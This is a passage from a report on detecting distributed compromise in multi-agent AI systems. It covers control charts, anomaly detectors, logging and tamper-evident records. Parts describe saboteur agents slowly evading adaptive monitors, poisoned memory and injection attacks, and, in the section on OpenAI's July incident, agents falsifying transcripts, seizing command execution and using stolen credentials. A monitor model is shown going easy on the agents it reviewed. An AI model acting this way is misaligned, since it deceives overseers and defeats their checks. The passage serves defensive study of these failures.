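The case in which six agents change is the most misleading. The median follows the majority, so the six look normal and the four that did not change look as if they had stopped working. Using the mean gives a common change of 6, with residuals of +4 for the six and −6 for the four, so the sound agents still look worse. An operator who quarantined the agents with the largest residuals would cut off the four sound agents and leave the other six running.

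The baselines can prevent this mistake. Before the monitor subtracts the common change, the differences are +10 for six agents and 0 for four, which shows which group changed. A monitor should check whether the differences fall into two groups before it uses their median. Even then, the group that changed may not be the one at fault. If new work requires 15 calls an hour, the four agents that still make 5 may be failing to do it.

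### A rise along the lines of delegation

Suppose the ten agents form a hierarchy in which an orchestrator directs three team leaders and each leader directs two workers. Every hour one more agent rises to 15 calls, starting with the orchestrator, and no agent rises before the one that directs it.

A monitor that judged each hour separately would classify this single event in four different ways. For the first four hours, the median change is 0 and the monitor finds one to four isolated deviations. In the fifth hour, half the agents have risen, the median is +5, and every agent has a residual of +5 or −5. From the sixth hour to the ninth, the agents that have not yet changed look abnormal. In the tenth hour, all the residuals are zero.

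The order in which the agents rose is better evidence. If that order were random, the orchestrator would have a 1 in 10 chance of rising first, and each team leader a 1 in 3 chance of rising before both of its workers. The chance that the whole order fits the hierarchy would be 1 in 270. If the orchestrator instead directed nine workers with no team leaders, the chance would be 1 in 10, so an order that fits the hierarchy would be much weaker evidence.

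The order in which agents deviate can show how a change spread through the group, but not whether the change was harmful. A large, legitimate job that the orchestrator passes down to its teams would produce the same order.

### What can move many agents at once

A shift shared across agents can have at least six causes. These causes differ in which agents they affect, when they affect them, and which experiment should make the shift disappear.

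| Cause | Who shifts, and when | Replay that should restore normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | All agents on the new version, from the switch | The same task with the old version |
| Changed prompt | Agents with the edited instructions, from their next run | The same task with the old instructions |
| New work | Agents that receive the new tasks, as these arrive | Earlier tasks with the current system |
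| Poisoned shared source | Agents that read the source, each after reading it | The same task without the source |
| Contagion | Agents that hear from an affected agent, one after another | The same task without the messages |
| Coordination | Agents that can signal to each other or share an incentive | Each agent alone, without the signals or the incentive |

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If the operator switches models at 9:00 and all ten agents' behavior changes at 9:05, the switch is the obvious explanation. But timing alone may not identify the cause, because operators often change several things at once, and a poisoned document may arrive the same morning.

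Checking what the changed agents were all exposed to can narrow down the possible causes. Suppose six of the ten agents read a certain supplier note, and exactly those six changed. A random set of six agents would match the readers only once in 210 cases. The match is weaker evidence if the same six agents also received the new model version, because either the note or the new version could then have caused the change.

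An operator can use an experiment to tell an isolated deviation from a systemic one. Bridgeford and Helm (2025) point out in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* that locating the cause of a shift generally takes controlled experiments or knowledge of the domain. The obvious experiment is to replay the same task in an isolated copy of the system, with no access to the real bank tool, and remove only the suspected source, in this case the note. The operator needs to run the task several times with the note and several times without it, because language models vary from run to run. If the checker approves a mismatched account in 18 of 20 runs with the note and 2 of 20 without it, the note is very probably the cause. If the checker still approves the account in 17 of 20 runs without the note, the operator has to look for another cause.

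A replay can also make a harmful source look harmless. In the poisoned batch, the new account number reached the checker through both the note and the orchestrator's instruction. Removing only one might change nothing, since the checker would still get the number from the other. To test whether the invoice caused the deviation, the operator has to remove everything that came from it.

Testing with control questions takes fewer resources. Bridgeford and Helm built 99 agents that each imitated a member of the US Congress, using that member's posts up to a given date. They asked the agents three sets of 100 questions, on public health, general politics, and sweets, at 14 dates between 2018 and 2024. Answers changed over time on all three topics, but the largest changes clustered significantly around the first two years of the pandemic only for public health (a rank correlation of 0.51, against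 0.34 for politics and 0.01 for sweets). The researchers used the questions about sweets to measure general drift (such as changes in writing style), which they could discount.

The operator of the invoice system could similarly ask its agents about changed bank accounts, ordinary invoices, and something unrelated. A shift in the answers on all three topics would suggest a model update, while a shift only on changed bank accounts would suggest a source about bank accounts. This extrapolates from one study of one very large event, and a single poisoned note would leave a much smaller trace.

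Whether deviations have a common cause or spread by contagion also affects how far the problem can spread. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes a shock that hits every agent on a shared model at once from a compromise that passes between agents, either through shared tools and credentials or through messages that persuade the recipient without exploiting any technical weakness. Under a stated condition, the two routes add up to one branching ratio, the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects. If the ratio is 0.6 for tools and credentials and 0.5 for messages, the compromise would die out through either route alone, but the total of 1.1 allows it to keep growing. An audit that covered only tools and credentials would find a ratio below 1 and miss the potential for continued growth.

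*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes contagion from miscoordination, which includes misread messages and faulty hand-offs. For example, if the checker keeps mistaking the reader's delivery dates for payment dates, both agents may look odd, and the remedy is a clearer message format.

### Why copies of one model are poor witnesses

Comparing an agent with its peers exposes a deviation only if the peers would behave differently in the same situation. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake, so the mistake becomes part of the common change and disappears from the residuals. Nearly all the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on one OpenAI model, and they would have looked normal when compared with each other.

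Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a method from reliability engineering that divides failures into a shared part and an independent part. If each agent fails with probability θ, and a fraction γ of this comes from a shared cause, then:

shared part = γθ

independent part = (θ − γθ) / (1 − γθ)

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of poisoned invoices. If their errors are independent, both miss the same invoice 1% of the time. If half of the failure probability is shared, both fail together 5% of the time, and in the other 95% of cases each has an independent 5.3% chance of missing the invoice. Both then miss it 5% + 95% × (5.3%)² = 5.3% of the time. Adding more checkers could not reduce this below 5%. If the whole failure probability is shared, a second checker adds nothing.

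In the researchers' own test, three different models listed the hazard statements on official web pages about chemicals, and a program kept each statement that at least two of them reported. On substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in 1 of 70, so it protected the system from the weaker models but did not clearly beat the best one. The exact rates mean little because the runs covered only seven substances, and all of Gemini's failures came from one of them.

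Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 349 models on one public leaderboard, a pair chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% for random choices. Across 71 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed, so more accurate models may be less useful for checking each other.

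When models make the same errors, a majority vote can pick the wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%. A monitor that treats disagreement with the group as suspicious would sometimes flag the only agent that was right.

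Review by other agents has a similar weakness. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that groups of agents writing and reviewing code reduced security flaws by up to 50% overall. But some kinds of flaw became more common over successive rounds in the code that reviewers approved, and models from different families shared many of the same blind spots.

All these results concern ordinary errors. Correlation under attack could be higher or lower, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) lists three things that can make supposedly independent models fail together: a shared hidden weakness, the same misleading context, and a common tool interface. A poisoned note gives every agent the same misleading context, whichever company made its model. Copies of the same model may have a further problem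 if the model is lenient towards its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tests for this by having a model judge the same output with and without a label attributing it to that model.

The most useful check is therefore one that uses different information. A simple program that looks up the old account number in the supplier register is no more capable than a second checker, but the poisoned note can't affect its result.

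### Control charts for a whole system

Bridgeford and Helm's method, the temporal data kernel perspective space, represents each agent by its answers to a fixed set of questions. It needs no access to the model's internals or to the agents' messages. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, turn it into a monitor of the whole system:

1. At each time step, every agent answers the same M questions, several times each if its answers vary.
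2. An embedding model converts the answers into vectors, and the monitor averages the vectors for each question.
3. The monitor calculates a distance between every pair of agents, including the same agent at different times.
4. It places each agent at each time as a point on a low-dimensional map, so that distances on the map match the calculated ones as closely as possible.
5. It compares the whole cloud of points at one time with the cloud at every other time, and reduces the state of the system at each time to one number, S(t).

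The distance in step 3 is:

D = (1/M) × ‖X(i, t) − X(j, s)‖

X(i, t) is the table of averaged vectors for agent i at time t, with one row per question, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. An agent whose answers stay the same hardly moves on the map. If only one agent changes, its point moves away from the others, whereas all the points move together if every agent changes in the same way.

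The control chart raises an alarm when S(t) is more than k standard deviations from its mean in a reference period. If the mean is 0.40, the standard deviation is 0.05 and k is 3, it raises an alarm when S(t) is below 0.25 or above 0.55. A fixed chart always uses the same early period as its reference, while an adaptive chart uses the most recent steps.

Helm and colleagues tested both kinds of chart on five GPT-4o-mini agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions. Ten of the questions had answers that changed over time, such as the weather or a share price, so healthy agents had to keep learning. A fixed chart calibrated on steps 100 to 300 raised repeated alarms as the system changed. An adaptive chart based on the last 200 steps raised few alarms.

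They then made one agent a saboteur. From step 400, it answered other agents with a planted phrase increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. When it reached this rate within 10 steps, S(t) jumped and the adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved with the system and S(t) stayed mostly inside them. In this slow attack, the other agents' accuracy fell gradually and settled at a lower level than after the sudden one. In 100 simulated repetitions that replaced the language model with a simple rule, the slow attack was almost indistinguishable from no attack at k = 5.

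An adaptive chart also leaves limited time to respond to a lasting shift. The reference period gradually fills with the new behaviour, and after 200 steps the compromised system counts as normal, so the chart is no more likely to raise an alarm than before the attack.

Helm and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough saboteurs can always evade an adaptive chart if the shift they want is below a certain size. The saboteurs need a roughly fixed number of false answers to produce the shift. As they spread these answers over more reference periods, the system changes less within each one, and the chance of an alarm approaches the ordinary false-alarm rate. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor must either flag legitimate learning or miss some slow attacks, but they have proved this only for their two kinds of chart. An operator could run the adaptive chart alongside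 a cumulative sum, since an attack slow enough to evade one may not evade the other.

Larger simulations, again without a language model, had up to 100,000 agents. In one, 100 saboteurs, or 0.1% of the population, got their phrase into the memories of 57% of the other agents, and the chart raised no more alarms than in clean runs. An agent with the phrase in memory won't necessarily repeat it, so 57% may overstate the damage.

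If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the false-alarm rate at k = 3 is about 0.3% per check, or about three false alarms in 1,000 steps. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not meet these conditions. They also calculated the map from the entire run, including steps after the attack, whereas a live monitor would have to fix the map in advance from a reference period. An attacker already active in that period could distort the map.

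The charts cover only the system as a whole, so they do not identify the agent responsible. For single agents, Bridgeford and Helm offer a test that compares two dates. It shuffles an agent's answers between the dates many times and checks whether the agent moved further on the map than the shuffled versions did. In simulations with an intended false-positive rate of 5%, the test flagged 5% to 10% of the agents that had not changed, or 5 to 10 false alarms per comparison with 99 agents. A stricter version comes close to 5% but misses slightly more real changes. Their test for a whole group randomly swaps the two dates for entire agents, and its false-positive rate stayed near 5% in most settings.

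Used together, the tests could distinguish some isolated deviations from systemic ones. If one agent has moved a long way and the group has not moved, the deviation is probably isolated. If the group has moved, the agent-level test helps little, because it compares each agent only with its own past and a common shift can trigger it for every agent. The monitor would first have to subtract the group's movement, as in the decomposition.

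The method relies on questions, so it can miss deviations that appear only in an agent's actions. A payer that answers every question correctly but pays the wrong account would not move on the map. Asking the questions also takes a lot of computing time. For the 99 agents, generating 25 answers to each question on one topic at one date took about three hours on a high-end graphics processor.

### LumiMAS

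An operator can monitor the agents' work instead of using questionnaires. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) records execution data, including running time, word counts, tool failures and repeated actions, along with embeddings of the language model's outputs. For each of these two kinds of data, it trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Because each autoencoder learns only from normal runs, it should reconstruct abnormal ones badly, and a large error triggers an alarm. A third autoencoder combines the compressed versions of both kinds of data.

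They trained the detectors on more than 2,000 normal runs per application and tested them on 200 runs, half of which contained a failure. The table gives F1 for each detector and the false-positive rate of the combined one:

| Failure | Execution only | Text only | Combined | Combined, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (invented information) | 0.722 | 0.689 | 0.733 | 12% |
| Bias | 0.605 | 0.632 | 0.661 | 33% |
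| Injection in the user's request | 0.734 | 0.819 | 0.803 | 24% |
| Injection in material an agent reads | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.941 | 6% |
| Poisoned memory | 0.626 | 0.714 | 0.536 | 65% |

Since half the test runs contained a failure, a detector that flagged every run would have an F1 of 0.667. The combined detector scored slightly lower on bias and much lower on poisoned memory. Text features alone worked better on poisoned memory, probably because the attack changes what agents write more than how they run. Merging the two kinds of features before compression raised F1 on poisoned memory to 0.745, but with 38% false positives.

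The 0.733 for hallucinations comes from a recall of 65% and a precision of 85%. If 1% of a deployed system's runs contained a hallucination, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 5%.

LumiMAS flags whole runs, so one language model then tries to classify the failure and another looks for the agent that started it. The classifier recognised 95% of the normal runs and reduced false positives by about 60% on average, but it was poor at telling failures apart and often labelled attacks as hallucinations. Solomon and colleagues suggest that the two look alike in the log because both make an agent's output depart from its input.

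Mistaking a poisoned note for a hallucination can lead to the wrong response. A hallucination is usually one agent's error, and running the task again may be enough. If the cause is a poisoned note in memory, the agent will read it again on the second run, and so will every other agent that uses the memory.

LumiMAS also flags harmless systemic changes as failures. Giving the agents of a travel-planning application a new weather tool raised the false-positive rate from 25% to 89%, while rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27%. The weather tool increased the common change in the decomposition, which the detector could not subtract. Retraining takes little more than an hour on an ordinary processor, but the operator first needs new runs that are known to be clean. If an attacker had poisoned the weather tool, retraining would make the detector treat the tool's effects as normal.

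### Quarantine, cut or stop

The operator has three main responses. Quarantining an agent is enough if that agent alone is at fault. If several agents have read the same bad material, the operator can cut off the shared source, for example by blocking a note, disconnecting a tool or going back to the old model version. Stopping the whole system is the safest response when the compromise is passing between agents and nobody knows how far it has gone.

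Suppose that for the invoice company a quarantine costs €1,000 in delayed work, cutting the shared memory costs €4,000, and stopping everything costs €20,000. A response that misses the cause leads to another €50,000 in damage. In thousands of euros, the costs are:

| Response | One agent at fault | Poisoned shared source | Spread between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine the agent | 1 | 51 | 51 |
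| Cut the source | 54 | 4 | 54 |
| Do both | 5 | 5 | 55 |
| Stop the system | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the operator gives the three causes probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the expected cost is €16,000 for quarantine, €44,000 for cutting the source, €10,000 for both and €20,000 for a full stop. Although a single faulty agent is the most likely explanation, it is worth cutting the source as well as quarantining the agent. With these figures, that holds whenever the probability of a poisoned source is above 8%. A full stop is cheaper than doing both when the probability of spread is above 30%, and it is always the cheapest of the four responses above 38%.

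The figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. In the HotPotQA test described earlier, cutting off flagged agents left many more tasks without an answer. Quarantining an agent can also disrupt the rest of the system. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) describes how a blocked agent can hold up agents waiting for it, and how a system built around one central agent fails when that agent does. Quarantining the orchestrator therefore effectively stops the whole system.

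Cutting off a source doesn't remove what agents have already copied from it, and it may leave the original cause in place. After OpenAI cleared its agents' message board, for example, the agents soon set up another. Stopping and restarting the whole system also leaves any poisoned note in stored memory.

The operator can limit the harm from a wrong guess by first pausing only irreversible actions. The payer would stop sending money while the other agents kept reading and checking invoices, and the operator would use the time to run replays.

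*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* recommends dividing a fleet of agents into segments and using different models to keep a compromise from spreading. If the company ran two invoice systems with separate memories, it could stop one and keep the other working. The second system would also serve as a comparison group, since its agents would never have read the note. A bad model update would still affect both systems if they ran on the same model.

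## What must be logged, and can the logs and the monitor be trusted?

An operator can replay a batch without the poisoned note only if a log shows that the checker read the note. Developers keep logs mostly to find bugs, and these logs often lack the details an investigator needs to connect one agent's work with another's. Agents may also be able to falsify the logs, and a monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may miss the same things they do.

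### What a joined analysis needs

| Record | In the invoice system | What the operator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| A stable identity for each agent | Which copy of the reader wrote the note | One faulty copy looks the same as a fault in every copy |
| A task identifier that survives delegation | The same batch number in all four agents' traces | Nothing ties the payment to the invoice behind it |
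| The order of events across machines | The reader wrote the note before the checker read it | Cause and effect can appear reversed |
| Tool inputs and results | The account number sent to the bank tool, and the bank's reply | The trace shows a payment but not where the money went |
| Reads and writes of shared memory | Who wrote the note, from which invoice, and who read it | Next month's payment has no visible link to the poisoned invoice |

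Each running copy of an agent needs an identifier that the system never reuses, stored with the copy's model version and instructions. A name such as "reader" isn't enough if the company runs three copies of the reader and restarts them every night. Without these records, the operator can't check whether the agents that changed are exactly those on a new version.

Clocks on different machines often disagree. In the poisoned batch, the reader wrote the note at 9:01 and the checker read it at 9:03. If the reader's clock is three minutes fast, the log dates the note to 9:04, and a search that moves only forward in time misses the link. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a more reliable method, in which each message carries a tracing label that links its sending to its receipt in the log.

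A counter can do the same for longer chains. Each agent adds 1 to its counter at every event and attaches the value to whatever it sends or stores. An agent that receives something updates its own counter:

new value = max(own value, received value) + 1

If the reader stores the note with the value 12 and the checker's counter is at 6, the checker's counter becomes 13 when it reads the note. An effect therefore always has a higher number than its cause, whatever the clocks show. But a higher number doesn't prove that one event caused another, since an unrelated event can also have a higher number.

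The times of individual actions are hard to recover later if they aren't logged. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received from OpenAI had only approximate start and end times, so the researchers had to estimate when each action happened. They could check their method against exact times for only 20 tool calls.

The record of a tool call should contain the exact input and result, because an agent's summary may leave out the part that matters. For the poisoned invoice, the record should include the original file with the injected line and the fields the reader extracted. Company founders Rune Kvist-Dattani and Rajiv Dattani recommend in an SC Media commentary saving copies of web pages and other outside material that agents read, since a page may change or disappear before anyone investigates.

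Memory records have to cover a long period. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes an outdated memory entry that an agent reads at step 3 and that causes a failure at step 18, and notes that OpenTelemetry's records don't capture how fresh a memory entry is. In the invoice system, the gap is a month, so a company that deletes its logs after two weeks would no longer have the reader's trace when the second payment goes out. The company should keep the record of each write at least as long as the entry stays in memory, and should record which version of a note each agent read, in case someone corrects the note later.

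### Linking an action to the job that authorised it

One agent may work on several jobs at once. Suppose the payer handles the invoice batch for the accounts department and refunds for the sales department, and its log mixes lookups and transfers from both. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that if a log doesn't record which job each action belonged to, there is more than one way to divide the actions between jobs that fits the log.

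The proof is short because it assumes that nothing in the log reveals the job. Real logs often contain hints, such as a supplier's name or an amount, that an investigator could use to guess the job. Still, guessing becomes less reliable as more jobs overlap, so it makes sense to record the job when the agent acts.

A session number is a poor substitute for a job identifier. Agents on different systems each start their own sessions, and a retry may start another, so one job can have many session numbers. A session number also doesn't show that one agent passed part of its job to another. Mishra and Sharad therefore give each delegated job an identifier and link it to the job it came from. An investigator can then trace a transfer back to the clerk who authorised the batch, or list everything the agents did for that batch.

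In their design, a gateway between the agents and their tools writes these records. The gateway itself logs the authenticated user, the tool and the time, and treats any labels the agent supplies as untrusted hints. If it can't match an action to a job, it records the job as "unknown", so that an investigator can tell an unassigned action from a gap in the log. In a small test, the gateway increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes and added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of tool calls. Mishra and Sharad expect more overhead at full scale.

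The gateway covers only actions that pass through it, and it doesn't check whether they are legitimate. It would correctly assign the fraudulent payment to the clerk's batch but wouldn't flag it as fraudulent. Next month's payment would belong to a new job with a new identifier, so only the memory records would connect it to the poisoned invoice.

### Tracing standards and security frameworks

Standards for these records exist but are incomplete. As *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) explains, the web standard W3C Trace Context carries tracing information between services in a message header. OpenTelemetry's conventions define what to record about calls to models, agents and tools. These conventions now have their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*. They now also cover workflows and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, but still had the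 status "Development" in November 2026.

An operator can follow OpenTelemetry's agent conventions and still lack important evidence, because they require an agent's identifier only "if applicable" and make recording instructions and messages optional. Vendors also have their own formats, and *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) compared several of them. In one, tool calls appear only inside the message history, so an investigator has to search the messages for them.

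A system that uses OpenTelemetry may still not link its agents' records. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes five agents that each write a separate log. To follow a request, someone has to combine the logs of all the agents it reached. If the agents passed the trace identifier to one another, the request could be followed directly.

Published security frameworks, which list risks and recommend controls, also have gaps. Nguyen and colleagues scored sixteen of them against 193 risks for multi-agent systems on a three-point scale. The minimum average they would expect was 2. The frameworks averaged 1.231 for risks from agents' unpredictable behaviour and 1.340 for data leakage. Five of the 193 risks were not addressed by any framework.

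The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative's framework scored highest overall, with 65.3% coverage. That figure may overstate how much it covers. If the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3, the framework averaged 1.96, and one that covered nothing would still get 33%. The scores also depend on the largely AI-generated list of risks, and they don't show whether the recommended controls work.

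Trace viewers often reduce a series of tool calls to a summary such as "Analyze data". An operator can expand the summary for one agent, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that there may be no single view of a chain that runs across several agents. The operator could then have a complete record of the poisoned batch and still not see how its parts fit together.

### The Agent Status Protocol

A missing record can mean that nothing happened, that the logging system dropped the record to save space, or that the agent crashed. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared way to tell a crash from a quiet period. Each agent registers with a status server and regularly sends it a heartbeat, a short message showing that it is still running. If the server receives nothing for 2.5 times the agreed interval (25 seconds for a 10-second interval), it marks the agent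 as unreachable.

An agent can keep sending heartbeats while its work is stuck, so the protocol has an optional counter that goes up after each completed step. Supervisors, safety monitors and other agents can also report on an agent. The server records who made each report and keeps the reports in an append-only history. If a safety monitor or a person marks an agent as quarantined, the agent's own reports can't clear that status.

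Monitors can register in the same way, which is the most useful feature for detecting distributed compromise. Suppose the monitor that reads the checker's messages crashes at 9:00 and restarts at 9:20. The status history shows the 20-minute gap, so the operator can review what the checker did in that time. In an ordinary alarm log, the gap would look like a period without problems. Gosmar and colleagues suggest restricting the affected agents until monitoring resumes. An attacker who can crash the monitor could then hold up the company's payments, but that is probably better than letting them through unchecked.

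The protocol would not have detected the poisoned invoice, because all four agents were running normally and completed their tasks, and status reports contain no messages or account numbers. Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent can send normal reports indefinitely. They present version 0.1 as a draft for discussion and report no tests of how well it works. The ranking of sources depends on credentials that prove who sent a report, but the draft leaves each operator to decide how to issue and revoke them.

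### Transcripts that agents falsified

In OpenAI's July incident, agents tried to alter their own transcripts because they believed ExploitGym's automatic scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering, and they estimated around 50% under looser criteria. Agents eventually gained control of part of the system that executed their commands, so the transcript could show one command while the system ran another.

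In one test, the transcript contains a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". The figure of about 7% given earlier is based on at least 96 transcripts with clear evidence of such falsified calls. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed some cases the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that started the main message board.

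The 7% is a share of transcripts, most of which run to millions of tokens, so the share of falsified calls is far smaller. Nearly all the transcripts come from agents that had found the board, where others were sharing the technique, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often agents falsify records elsewhere.

All the falsified calls that Wijk and colleagues found were obvious, small tests. They looked for subtler forgeries and found none. They argue that if agents had erased the evidence of large forgeries, some less successful attempts would probably have turned up. This is plausible, but they concede that a good enough forgery might leave no trace in the transcript.

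Some evidence remained because the transcript correctly recorded the actions that the agents had to take to set up the falsification. The agents also showed little interest in changing their written reasoning, which often stated openly what they were doing. Monitoring shouldn't rely on such openness, because these agents were trying to fool a scorer that they thought would ignore their reasoning. Agents that wanted to fool human investigators might be more careful.

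### Records outside the agent's reach

Agents in the incident could edit or delete the log files inside their own sandboxes, but some recognised that this was useless because the real transcript was stored elsewhere. An operator should therefore send every record to a separate system immediately and give the agents no credentials to change it. A separate log can still be wrong if the program that supplies it is compromised. When agents took over part of the system that ran their commands, false results could reach the real transcript.

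The program that writes the record should therefore also run outside the agent's machine. In the invoice system, a gateway in front of the bank tool could log each transfer. The payer could still describe the payment falsely in its own trace, but the gateway would have a record of the account number sent to the bank.

Append-only storage protects records after the system has written them. One common method links each entry to the one before it:

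hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

H is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single digit in an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer fits the fingerprint of the next entry. An intruder who fully controls the storage could recalculate all the later fingerprints or cut off the end of the log. The operator can detect both by regularly sending the number of entries and the latest fingerprint to a system that the intruder can't reach.

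These measures don't ensure that log entries are true, so the operator also needs to compare logs from independent sources. Every transfer in the payer's trace should match one in the bank's statement by amount and account. A transfer that appears only in the statement suggests that the payer's trace is incomplete or falsified, and one that appears only in the trace may never have taken place. If both records contain the same payment reference, a simple program can compare every payment.

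Similarly, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. Sandbox resets had erased some of the rest. The message board was also imperfect evidence, because agents had gained administrator access to the package store before OpenAI copied it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages, but they can't rule it out.

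### A monitor built on the agents' own model

If the monitor runs on the same model as the checker, a note that misleads the checker may also mislead the monitor. The monitor's overall recall can hide this. Suppose attackers send the checker 1,000 poisoned notes and it accepts 100 of them. The monitor flags 810 of the 900 rejected notes but only 20 of the 100 accepted ones. Its overall recall is 83%, but its recall is only 20% for the attacks that would have caused a loss. Operators should therefore measure recall separately for attacks that misled the agents.

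A shared model could also cause problems if agents cooperate against the operator, because a model that helps other agents with a forbidden plan might also help them when it reviews their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues raise this concern about GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and then helped them analyse it.

The investigators found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. Sol's report didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When they had Sol review the case again, it suggested that the first report may have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

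We would expect this from a monitor that shares the agents' faults, but it isn't proof. Only about 5% of the attacking agents ran on Sol, and the investigators report no comparison with a model from another company. Any model might be too lenient after reading a long account from one side. Sol also made mistakes unrelated to leniency, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart.

Using another company's model only partly reduces the risk of shared errors, while a fixed check against the supplier register avoids it. For judgements that need a language model, operators can mix in transcripts for which people have already worked out the right answer. If the monitor clears a transcript known to contain deception, operators should trust its other reports less. They should also read a random sample of the cases it cleared, because checking only its alarms won't show what it missed.

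### Privacy and shared records

The records that make an attack easier to detect also reveal more about the system's users. The Agent Status Protocol's reports expose little because they leave out the content of messages, but that means they also leave out the phrase "bank change confirmed". Mishra and Sharad's gateway can record that a job suddenly involved a new kind of sensitive data without storing the data. It couldn't show that the new bank details came from an invoice rather than the supplier register unless the operator also recorded the source of each value.

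At a large provider, joining records means comparing the conversations of unrelated customers. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to do this without staff reading the conversations. A model summarises each conversation and groups similar summaries, and analysts see a general description of each group. Anthropic reported that Clio revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules.

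Clio leaves out very small groups because their descriptions might identify someone, so it can miss small operations. If the minimum were 50 accounts, a fraudster with 20 would stay hidden unless their requests fell into a larger group. The later monitor by Brown and colleagues can act on much smaller groups, but only by storing and comparing the text of customers' requests. When it raises a false alarm, innocent customers therefore lose some privacy as well as having their requests refused.

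Sharing records between companies raises further problems. Kvist-Dattani and Dattani call for a common format for incident reports, so that other companies can test whether their own agents have the same weakness. They acknowledge that companies fear legal liability and the release of sensitive data, so they suggest anonymous reports. An anonymous report that an invoice had changed a supplier's bank details would help other companies test their agents, but if it left out the account number, they couldn't check whether they had paid the same fraudster.

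Companies could share fingerprints of account numbers instead. Suppose a fraudster sends invoices to 200 companies under different suppliers' names, always with the same new account. Each company sees one change of bank, but a shared list would show the same fingerprint at many of them. If the fingerprints were ordinary hashes, a computer that tests a billion numbers a second could recover any ten-digit account number within ten seconds. The companies would therefore need a hash that depends on a secret key, and a trusted organisation to hold the key and do the matching. Matching finds only identical values, so it would miss a fraudster who used a new account for each company, or a shared attack whose text had been reworded.
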